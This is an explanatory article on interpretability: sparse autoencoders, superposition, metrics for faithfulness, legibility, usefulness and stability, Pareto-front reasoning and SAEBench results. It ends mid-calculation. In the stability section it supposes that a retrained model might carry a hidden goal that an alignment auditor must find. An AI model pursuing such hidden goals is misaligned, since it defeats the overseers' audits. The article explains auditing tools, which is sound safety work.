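# Why no single decomposition of a neural network serves every goal of interpretability

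## What is a decomposition, and what four things are asked of it?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. A large language model contains billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the program it produces, and a person learns almost nothing from reading the raw weights. Most interpretability work therefore starts by breaking the network into parts. A decomposition is a way of writing a network's activations, weights or computation as a set of parts that people can study separately.

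Researchers want four things from the parts of a decomposition. The parts should match what the network computes (faithfulness), make sense to a reader (legibility), help with some practical job (usefulness) and come out the same when someone repeats the analysis (stability). Nothing guarantees that one decomposition can have all four properties. Researchers don't yet know whether the difficulty comes from today's methods or from the goals themselves. The question matters most where people rely on decompositions to check an AI system for dangerous behaviour.

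### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a list called the residual stream passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers loosely call each entry in these lists a neuron.

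Neurons look like the natural parts to study, but only some have one clear meaning. A neuron's meaning would be clear if it fired only on the word "blue" and turning it up made the model write about blue things. Early researchers found some neurons of this sort, including ones that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires on city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

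The leading explanation is superposition. A network may need to track far more concepts than it has neurons, in which case, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, it cannot give each concept a separate neuron. It can instead give each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, and let the directions overlap. A team at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important concepts when all five were present most of the time, but stored more of them in overlapping directions when each was rare.

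Rarity matters because overlapping directions interfere. Suppose two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.6. A concept present at strength 5 along one direction then registers as 0.6 × 5 = 3 along the other, even if the other concept is absent. Zhao writes the general rule for the reading along a concept's direction as the concept's true strength plus a cross-talk term for each other concept. If only a few concepts are present at a time, most of those terms are zero and the network can tolerate the rest.

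Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with enough neurons for every concept. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, researchers need some other unit if meaning does not correspond to single neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

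The most widely studied alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct each of a model's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers run a lot of text through the language model, collect the activations at one place in it, and train the SAE on them without changing the language model.

Each activation *x* goes through two steps. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias to each result and sets negative values to zero:

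*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

The result *z* is the sparse code. It has one number for every dictionary entry, and most of them are zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active entries, each scaled by its number in the code:

*x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

A feature is one entry of this dictionary, together with the direction it writes and the inputs that activate it. The dictionary normally has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 200 SAEs with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features. The SAEs that people find easiest to interpret usually have an L0, the average number of features active on a token, between 20 and 200.

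Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in the code, multiplied by λ, a weight the analyst chooses. This sum stands in for the number of active features, which would be a more natural penalty but gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Designers also fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions, without making the code any sparser. A popular variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers in the code.

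In a small example of this trade-off, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three features: dates, with direction (1, 0); city names, with direction (0, 1); and computer code, with direction (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are polysemantic, since dates and computer code raise the first, and city names and computer code raise the second. A token produces the activation (3.1, 3.9). The SAE has no biases, and its encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction, giving 3.1 for dates, 3.9 for city names and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98 for computer code. A top-k SAE with *k* = 1 keeps only the largest value, so its sparse code is (0, 0, 4.98). The decoder returns about (2.99, 3.98), and the squared error is about 0.02.

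A second account of the same token sets the date feature to 3.1 and the city feature to 3.9, and rebuilds the activation exactly. Which account has the lower penalised loss depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the computer-code account has a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 × 4.98, or about 0.52, while the date-and-city account has a loss of 0.1 × 7.0 = 0.70, so training pushes the SAE towards the less accurate account. When λ is below about 0.01, the date-and-city account has the lower loss. The penalty also lowers the strength of the features that stay active. At λ = 0.1, the best value for the computer-code feature is 4.93 instead of 4.98, a bias that researchers call shrinkage.

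This arithmetic does not determine whether the token came from a program or from a sentence about a date in some city. Sparsity is an assumption about how the network stores information, and the analyst decides how strongly to impose it.

### Other kinds of parts

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation for one behaviour, such as naming a year later than the one in the prompt. To test it, they typically replace all values outside the circuit with those from a different input and check whether the network still shows the behaviour.

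Weight components come from splitting the network's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler pieces that add up to the original weights. Researchers hope the network needs only a few of these pieces on any one input, so that each piece corresponds to a recognisable step of the computation.

Free-text explanation methods use a language model to describe an activation's content in ordinary sentences, without a dictionary of features. Natural language autoencoders, a recent version, add a second model that must rebuild the activation from the text.

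### How researchers measure the four goals

Separate scores for each goal let researchers compare tools and draw a Pareto front, the set of tools for which no other available tool scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The comparison can be no better than the scores, and each standard score is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. For an SAE, the usual test is to replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction in mid-run and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a score called loss recovered:

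(*H** − *H*₀) / (*H*_orig − *H*₀)

Here *H*_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, *H** is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and *H*₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If those losses were 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the score would be 0.98, even though a rise of 0.2 can be a real drop in ability. The score is high largely because zeroing a layer raises the loss so much, so the raw change in loss is worth reporting as well.

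Reconstruction is also only part of faithfulness. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token. It could rebuild every activation perfectly and explain nothing, since it would amount to a lookup table. Barez and colleagues therefore count loss recovered as a measure of completeness and also ask for causal tests of individual features. These tests check whether removing a feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether activating it leaves other behaviours unchanged.

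Legibility is how well a person, or a language model standing in for one, can understand an explanation and use it to make predictions. The standard measure is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads text that activates a feature and writes a short description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature and which were chosen at random. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the fraction of correct predictions.

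Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran such a test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score across their SAEs with 32,768 features was 0.72. A feature whose description began "Adverbs indicating frequency" scored 0.99, and one that the model described as "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49.

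The score measures only when a feature fires, not what the firing does to the model's output. It can also be misleadingly high. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs produced plausible-looking descriptions even for untrained transformers with random weights. Barez and colleagues recommend a more direct measure, which is how much better people predict the model's behaviour after seeing the explanation. Studies with human subjects are slow and expensive, so most papers report the automated score.

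Usefulness is how much a tool improves results on a task outside interpretability. In unlearning, for example, the experimenter finds features that fire on biology text, forces them to negative values whenever they activate, and checks whether the model gets worse at questions about hazardous biology while keeping its other knowledge. In steering, the experimenter adds a feature's direction to the activations to push the model towards a concept. The steering score that Wang and colleagues use is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether the concept is present, how well the output follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method scores nothing if it produces the concept in gibberish.

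These numbers need to be compared with results from methods that use no decomposition. Karvonen and colleagues report that baseline methods beat SAEs on several tasks in their benchmark. An SAE can therefore outperform other SAEs and still be a poor choice for a task.

Stability is how much an explanation stays the same when someone repeats the analysis with something changed. The standard way to measure it is by the overlap between runs. For SAEs, Paulo and Belrose pair each feature in one run with a single partner in the other. They count the feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For circuits, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits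 share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each, with 10 in common, score 10/30, or 0.33.

### Four kinds of stability

An overlap figure means little until one knows what changed between the runs. The literature uses "stability" for at least four different things.

**Stability to the tool's seed.** The seed determines the random numbers from which SAE training starts. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on a small model, Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds, and the two shared 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two papers used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so the higher figure doesn't contradict the lower ones.

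An analyst tests **stability to the data** by giving the tool a different sample, or a different amount, of text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one setting on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so an analyst could not have told from a good reconstruction score that the features were different. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a similar problem with circuits, which can change with a new batch of examples from the same source or when someone rephrases the prompts.

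**Stability to the analyst's choices.** Every method has settings, and reasonable people set them differently. Méloux and colleagues held the data fixed and changed how their circuit-finding method averaged its scores and overwrote activations. For one task on a small Llama model, the two resulting circuits had 10 and 28 connections and an overlap of 0.086, which works out to three shared connections.

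Settings also affect how much the seed matters. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds when *k* was 64, and almost none were when *k* was 256. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that matches across seeds fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 features, although the largest SAE also had twice as many active features per token. An analyst who picks a bigger dictionary for finer detail may get less repeatable features without noticing.

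**Stability to retraining of the model under study** concerns whether a language model trained again from a different seed works in the same way. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, compared behaviour by measuring how often models that differed only in their seed gave the same answers, corrected for chance agreement. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examined the internal structure of four small models trained in the same setting and found it very similar at large scale, with differences in the detail.

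How much each kind matters depends on who is using the decomposition. An alignment auditor looks for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour, usually in a single model with fixed weights. If two teams apply the same sort of tool to that model and find different features, the difference must come from the seed, the data or the analysts' choices, because the model has not changed. Before acting on a finding, the auditor has to know whether it still holds when any of these changes.

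Retraining a model helps show whether a finding also holds for closely related models. This matters to a scientist looking for general laws and to a developer who hopes that an audit of one version will carry over to the next. It matters less to someone deciding whether to release a particular model. If one training run in fifty produced a model with a hidden goal, that model would be dangerous even if the other forty-nine had no such goal. An outside team can often train an SAE several times, but it can hardly ask a developer to train a frontier model again.

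## How can a Pareto front show that two goals conflict?

Ranking two tools is easy when one of them is at least as good as the other on every goal. Write *f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₖ(*x*) for the scores of tool *x* on *k* goals, where higher is better. Tool *x* dominates tool *y* if

*f*ⱼ(*x*) ≥ *f*ⱼ(*y*) for every goal *j*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) > *f*ᵢ(*y*) for at least one goal *i*.

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, give this definition in a study of optimisation problems with many goals. The Pareto front is then the set of undominated tools. Here are invented scores for four tools:

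| Tool | Faithfulness | Legibility | Usefulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

B scores better than C on all four goals, so B dominates C, and nobody who accepts these scores has a reason to use C. Neither member of any other pair dominates the other. For example, A is more faithful and more stable than D, but D is more legible and more useful. The front therefore consists of A, B and D.

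### Choosing one tool from the front

Someone who needs a single tool has to add their own preference. They most commonly do this with a weighted sum, where they give each goal a weight, multiply each score by its goal's weight, and pick the tool with the highest total. The weights below are in the same order as the goals.

| Tool | Equal weights | Weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2) | Weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) |
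|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | **0.700** | 0.540 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.650 | **0.670** |
| C | 0.525 | 0.565 | 0.585 |
| D | **0.625** | 0.620 | 0.610 |

D scores highest when all goals have equal weight, A when faithfulness has half the weight, and B when legibility has half. C can't score highest under any weights, because B scores higher than C on every goal.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the units of the scores. Suppose we halve the usefulness scale, so that A, B and D score 0.25, 0.20 and 0.375. The equal-weight totals become about 0.54, 0.55 and 0.53, and B now comes first, although the tools haven't changed. Changing the units doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on the order of the scores on each goal.

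A weighted sum can also miss options on a Pareto front. Suppose three tools score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. None dominates another. If the first goal has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the balanced tool never has the highest total. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) explain in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* that a weighted sum can find only the parts of a front that bulge outwards. They also use Chebyshev scalarisation, which doesn't have this limit. In its basic form, it picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal scores is smallest. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest unweighted shortfalls are 1, 1 and 0.6, so it picks the balanced tool.

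The other common way to choose is to set minimum levels for some goals and maximise another. If the second goal must reach 0.3, the balanced tool is the best choice of the three for the first goal. Among the four tools in the table, the most useful with faithfulness of at least 0.65 is D. Raising the minimum to 0.70 rules out D and leaves A as the most useful. No tool has both legibility of at least 0.6 and usefulness of at least 0.5. Setting minimums makes this clear, whereas choosing by weighted sum would still produce a winner, without showing that it failed a requirement.

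Minimum levels make sense when a tool is useless below some standard, and weights when a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another.

### Three meanings of "the goals conflict"

People who say that two goals conflict may mean that no method anyone has tried dominates the others. That claim covers only the methods on a finite list. It is true of A, B and D, but nothing so far rules out a fifth tool with scores (0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60), which would dominate all four.

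They may instead mean that the front slopes downward, so that tools that do better on one goal do worse on the other. With only two goals, every front with at least two distinct points slopes downward by definition, because a tool that beat another on both goals would exclude it from the front. A downward slope alone is therefore uninformative. It is more useful to know how steep the slope is, and whether that steepness persists when someone varies a setting such as the sparsity weight λ over a wide range.

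A front over four goals can also hide which of them conflict. In the table, A beats B and D on both faithfulness and stability, so a front over those two goals is a single point and gives no sign of a conflict between them. A front over legibility and stability, by contrast, includes all three tools, and stability falls from 0.60 to 0.55 to 0.50 as legibility rises from 0.40 to 0.55 to 0.80. Finding out whether two goals conflict requires comparing the tools on those two goals, with the others held steady or at least reported.

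In the early days of SAEs, researchers proposed a Pareto front between damage to the language model's prediction loss and explainability, meaning whether someone could write descriptions that were necessary and sufficient for predicting when each feature activates. Progress would mean pushing the front outward. A related front, between reconstruction and sparsity, did move in 2024. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, improved the trade-off by changing how the sparsity penalty acts, so the penalty had caused part of the earlier trade-off.

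In the strongest sense, two goals conflict if no possible method can do better than the front. Accuracy and sparsity in an SAE don't have to conflict in this sense. Although an SAE that copies its input is perfectly accurate and not sparse at all, an infinitely wide lookup-table SAE is both perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible. The conflict can be unavoidable only if something else, such as the size of the dictionary, is limited.

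Only a proof can establish the strongest claim, and the methods it covers have to be stated. Take the example SAE, with feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). One feature can rebuild an activation exactly only if the activation is a multiple of that feature's direction. The activation (3.1, 3.9) is not a multiple of any of the three, so no encoder can achieve zero error on that token with one active feature. This proof covers every encoder, but only for that dictionary. An SAE with a feature in the direction (0.62, 0.78), rounded to two decimal places, could rebuild the activation exactly from that feature alone.

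Computers can find such guarantees for some restricted classes of explanation. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) combines a search for candidate explanations with a Boolean satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values meets a list of conditions. The solver can establish that no nearby candidate offers a better combination of accuracy and explainability. Earlier methods tried to rule out better candidates across the whole class, but they returned no solution on the larger benchmarks. Impossibility theorems are meant to cover much broader classes, but their assumptions also need checking.

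Without a proof that two goals conflict, a slope in the measured front has two possible causes, and a plot looks the same in both cases. Celik and colleagues distinguish strong conflicts, in which the goals themselves compete, from weak conflicts, in which training gets stuck at a poor solution even though a better one may exist. Their example of a strong conflict is fairness against accuracy, and their example of a weak one is training a network on several tasks at once, which sometimes helps each task and sometimes harms it. Neural network training generally finds local optima at best, so the measured front may lie well inside the true one.

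### How often chance alone leaves tools undominated

Even as evidence that today's methods face a trade-off, a lack of dominance is weak. Suppose the scores are meaningless, each one an independent random number. Tool *x* then beats tool *y* on any given goal with probability 1/2, and on all *k* goals with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The reverse is equally likely. The probability that neither dominates the other is therefore

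1 − 2 × 2⁻ᵏ = 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ.

If scores are random and independent, the probability that two tools are incomparable, meaning each beats the other on at least one goal, is 1/2 for two goals, 7/8 for four, and 127/128 for eight. The four tools in the table form six pairs, of which five are incomparable. Random scores on four goals would produce an average of 5.25 incomparable pairs.

Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give an exact formula for the chance that one of *n* such tools is undominated:

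*p* = Σ (−1)ᵘ⁻¹ × C(*n* − 1, *u* − 1) / *u*ᵏ, summed from *u* = 1 to *n*,

where C(*n* − 1, *u* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *u* − 1 things from *n* − 1. With four tools and four scores, this is 1 − 3/16 + 3/81 − 1/256, or about 0.846, so 3.38 of the four tools should be on the front by luck alone. The example has three. With seven tools and eight scores, the number of metrics in SAEBench, the expected front contains 6.85 of the seven.

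Testing more tools makes dominance more informative. With 1,000 tools and four random scores, the formula puts only about 76 on the front. Jacobovic and Zuk show that almost no tools are on the front when the number of scores is far below the natural logarithm of the number of tools, and almost all are when it is far above. For 1,000 tools, that logarithm is about 7. Allmendinger and colleagues saw the same pattern in artificial optimisation problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Under 5% of solutions were on the front with two goals, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

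The reverse finding, that one tool beats another on every score, is much stronger evidence. With eight independent scores, a tool named in advance would do this by chance only once in 256 comparisons.

Apart from ties, adding metrics to a benchmark can add tools to the Pareto front but can't remove them, because a tool that beats each rival on at least one metric still does so when more are measured. Benchmarks of methods that score how much each part of an input mattered now use many metrics. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites one by Klein and colleagues that tested 17 methods on 20 metrics and found that conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. If 20 metrics were independent and random, one method would dominate another in only about one pair in 524,000, so the lack of an overall winner in such a benchmark doesn't show that the goals conflict.

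### Correlated metrics and noisy scores

Real scores are not independent. If careful training improves every score, the scores are positively correlated and dominance is more likely than the formula implies. A front that stays crowded despite this correlation is better evidence of a trade-off than the same front among unrelated scores. A conflict between two goals would produce a negative correlation, which makes dominance less likely. But a third factor, such as dictionary size, can also produce one by raising one score and lowering the other in the particular tools tested.

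Two metrics for the same goal can rank explanations differently, which can look like a conflict between goals. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to a sentence's score if either of two words is present and 0.4 if a third word is present, and a sentence contains all three, for a total of 1. One explanation names the first word and a rival names the third. A sufficiency test keeps only the named word. The score is then 0.6 for the first explanation and 0.4 for its rival, so the first looks more faithful. A comprehensiveness test removes only the named word. Removing the first word changes nothing, because the second word still adds 0.6, while removing the third lowers the score by 0.4, so the rival looks more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that these two criteria and a third, infidelity, can each rank the same explanations differently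 from the others. A front of faithfulness against legibility may therefore change shape with the choice of faithfulness metric, so a credible conflict between the two goals should still appear when that metric is changed.

Noise also adds options to the front. *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (2019) calculates the probability that one option dominates another by multiplying the probabilities that it is better on each goal. This assumes that the errors on different goals are independent. If noisy measurements give B a 90% chance of being better than C on each of the four goals, the chance that B dominates C is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With eight goals, it falls to about 43%.

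A bad tool can stay on the front with a tiny lead on one goal. In the example, a tool with scores (0.91, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) would be undominated because it beats A by 0.01 on faithfulness. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025) examines this problem in automated search, where such solutions are hard to eliminate because they are slightly better than good solutions on some goals but far worse on others.

One remedy is to ignore differences too small to matter. However, Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that a statistically insignificant difference is not evidence that two methods are equal, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. To claim that one tool dominates another, an analyst needs evidence that it is at least as good on every goal. Following Krishnamachari's advice, the analyst would choose a margin before seeing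 the results, say 0.02, and accept "at least as good" only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above −0.02.

That interval must come from repeating the steps whose results could have varied. Testing one trained SAE on a million tokens gives a precise score for that SAE but almost no information about how the score would change with another training seed, because all the measurements share the same seed. Krishnamachari suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum and considers thirty comfortable.

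### Changing one design choice at a time

Tools usually differ in many ways, so a front made from finished tools can't show which difference caused a trade-off. To find out, an experimenter can run an ablation, which means removing, adding or replacing one component while keeping everything else the same, then measuring all the goals again. If the change improves one goal and leaves the others unchanged, the original tool was not at the limit, and its poor score on that goal was avoidable. If one goal improves and another gets worse, the design choice trades one for the other, at least in that setting.

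A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 found an apparent conflict between faithfulness to the model's output and stability across seeds, then found a training objective that achieved both. Apollo Research's *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End to End Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained end to end, which penalises changes in the language model's final output instead of errors in the rebuilt activations. The end-to-end SAEs preserved more of the model's performance for a given number of active features, but they did not reliably find the same directions when the seed changed. A third version kept the end-to-end objective and added a penalty for reconstruction errors at all later layers. It kept the performance advantage and its features were stable across seeds, which showed that the instability had come from what the original end-to-end objective left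 unconstrained.

An ablation needs a fair comparison at each step. Suppose a new design raises the language model's loss by 0.15 with an L0 of 100, and the old design raises it by 0.30 with an L0 of 20. The new design is more accurate but less sparse, and the old one might do just as well if it were allowed 100 features. Krishnamachari recommends running each method over a range of settings and comparing the resulting fronts. If the new design has lower loss at every L0, the change has improved the front. If the fronts coincide, the original results differed only because the designs were run at different points on the same front.

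Testing one change at a time can also miss improvements that require two changes together. Suppose an SAE scores 0.70 for faithfulness and 0.60 for legibility. A new training loss alone gives 0.75 and 0.50, and a larger dictionary alone gives 0.65 and 0.60. Neither change looks worth making, and the first seems to prove that the goals conflict. Yet both changes together might give 0.80 and 0.65, which dominates the original. Finding such improvements requires testing combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Five design choices with three options each make 243 combinations, or 2,430 SAEs with ten seeds per combination.

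## Which sparse autoencoder is best?

Until about 2025, researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by one plot, reconstruction quality against L0, and counted a new design as an improvement if its curve lay above the old one's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the case for Gated SAEs this way in 2024. A Gated SAE chooses the active features in one calculation and sets their strengths in another. It applies the penalty only to the first, which avoids the shrinkage that an ordinary penalty causes. Top-k SAEs avoid shrinkage because they have no penalty, and they also beat the ordinary design on the plot.

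There was weaker evidence that the new designs had more readable features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that papers on new designs usually led with the plot, while their interpretability results were often inconclusive.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare designs on eight scores. They trained seven designs on the same text in the same order. Besides the ordinary, Gated and top-k SAEs, these included:

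- BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more features than others
- JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and switches the feature off below it
- P-annealing, which changes the penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active features
- Matryoshka, which trains several dictionaries of different sizes inside one another

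Each design was trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640.

The eight scores include loss recovered, automated interpretability, unlearning and sparse probing. Sparse probing tests whether a single feature tracks a known concept. For sentiment, for example, the experimenter finds the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative reviews, then trains a simple classifier on that feature alone.

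Three more scores test whether the SAE keeps concepts separate. In RAVEL, the experimenter copies feature values from one city's name to another's to change a single fact. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The experimenter sets the gender features to zero and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart. In targeted probe perturbation, the experimenter removes the features for one topic and checks whether only the classifier for that topic gets worse.

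The eighth score measures feature absorption, a fault that sparsity itself encourages.

### How sparsity can spoil a readable feature

Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. If both features fire at strength 1, the sparsity penalty on this token is 2λ.

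Training can find a cheaper solution. It can tilt the "short" feature's direction towards the S direction and turn down the S feature on this token to compensate. If a fraction δ of the S signal moves across, the S feature fires at 1 − δ and the "short" feature at √(1 + δ²). The penalty becomes

λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)).

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, but the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ as δ increases. At δ = 1, the S feature doesn't fire on "short". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that when one concept always comes with a broader one, the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases, provided that the narrower concept sometimes occurs.

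The damaged feature still looks readable. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, it fires on 95% of the tokens that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. An automated interpretability test would probably not detect the gaps, because the missed tokens are rare in the passages it samples. Someone using the feature to find every token that starts with S would get an incomplete list without knowing it.

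Larger dictionaries have more room for narrow features and so more opportunities for absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. With 300 features, the SAE had one feature that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". With 1,000 features, it had a separate "Lily" feature, and the general feature no longer fired on that name.

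### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to prevent this. It orders its features and trains several dictionaries at once: the first *m*₁ features, the first *m*₂, and so on up to the full set. Each has to rebuild the activation without help from later features. The loss adds up their errors:

loss = Σ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖², summed over the dictionary sizes *m*,

where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. (There is also a small term to revive features that never fire.) Because the smallest dictionary has room only for general features, its feature for female words must fire on "Lily" or leave a larger error.

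In the "short" example, suppose the smaller dictionary contains only the S feature. Its squared error on "short" is 1 + δ², so full absorption doubles the error from 1 to 2. With λ = 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when δ is about 0.05, so nesting removes most of the absorption in this case, but not all.

### The results

Matryoshka SAEs look mediocre when judged by reconstruction at a given sparsity. At L0 values below 100, Karvonen and colleagues rank BatchTopK first for reconstruction, followed by top-k, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and the ordinary SAE. Yet for dictionaries of 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, with L0 between 40 and 200, they report that Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight scores: absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and sparse probing. Their advantage was 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. It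 is safer to count four clear leads, because the designs differed little on sparse probing and Karvonen and colleagues call the Matryoshka result there only "near best" in an online summary.

If all eight scores were independent and random, one of the seven designs would lead on at least five of them about 1.6% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this calculation overstates the evidence against it because several of the scores measure much the same ability to isolate a concept.

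The benchmark's Matryoshka SAE is a BatchTopK SAE with the nested loss added, so comparing the two is close to an ablation of that loss. The nested loss improved how well the SAE isolated concepts but made reconstruction slightly worse. BatchTopK is therefore the better choice for rebuilding activations accurately at low L0, and Matryoshka is better for finding or removing a concept using a few features.

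That advice depends on dictionary size. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for all designs, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Spurious correlation removal got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the Matryoshka advantage may shrink or disappear in small dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs also had no advantage on spurious correlation removal in the smaller model, Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

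No single L0 was best on every metric either. Low values often helped automated interpretability, while higher values reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Above 200, the Matryoshka design was often no longer the best, and the ordinary SAE had the best sparse probing scores of all, although it was the worst at reconstruction.

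Nesting also leaves some faults unfixed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will appear across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Is L0 a free choice?

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that most points on a plot of reconstruction against L0 give the wrong features, although the plot implies that every point on the curve is a legitimate choice.

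They tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the true concepts. In the smallest test, five concepts each appeared 40% of the time, so two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started another SAE from the correct answer and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that answer. If one concept tended to appear with the other four, each of their features came to include some of its direction, or a negative amount of it if the concept tended to be absent when they were present. In a language model, the negative case could put a meaningless negative "Harry Potter" component into a feature for French poetry.

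A short calculation shows why mixing pays. Suppose concept B is present on a fraction *q* of the tokens that contain concept A, both at strength 1, and the SAE can use only one feature per token. If A's feature writes only A, the squared error is 1 whenever B is present, or *q* on average. If the feature also writes an amount *t* of B, the average error is

(1 − *q*)*t*² + *q*(1 − *t*)².

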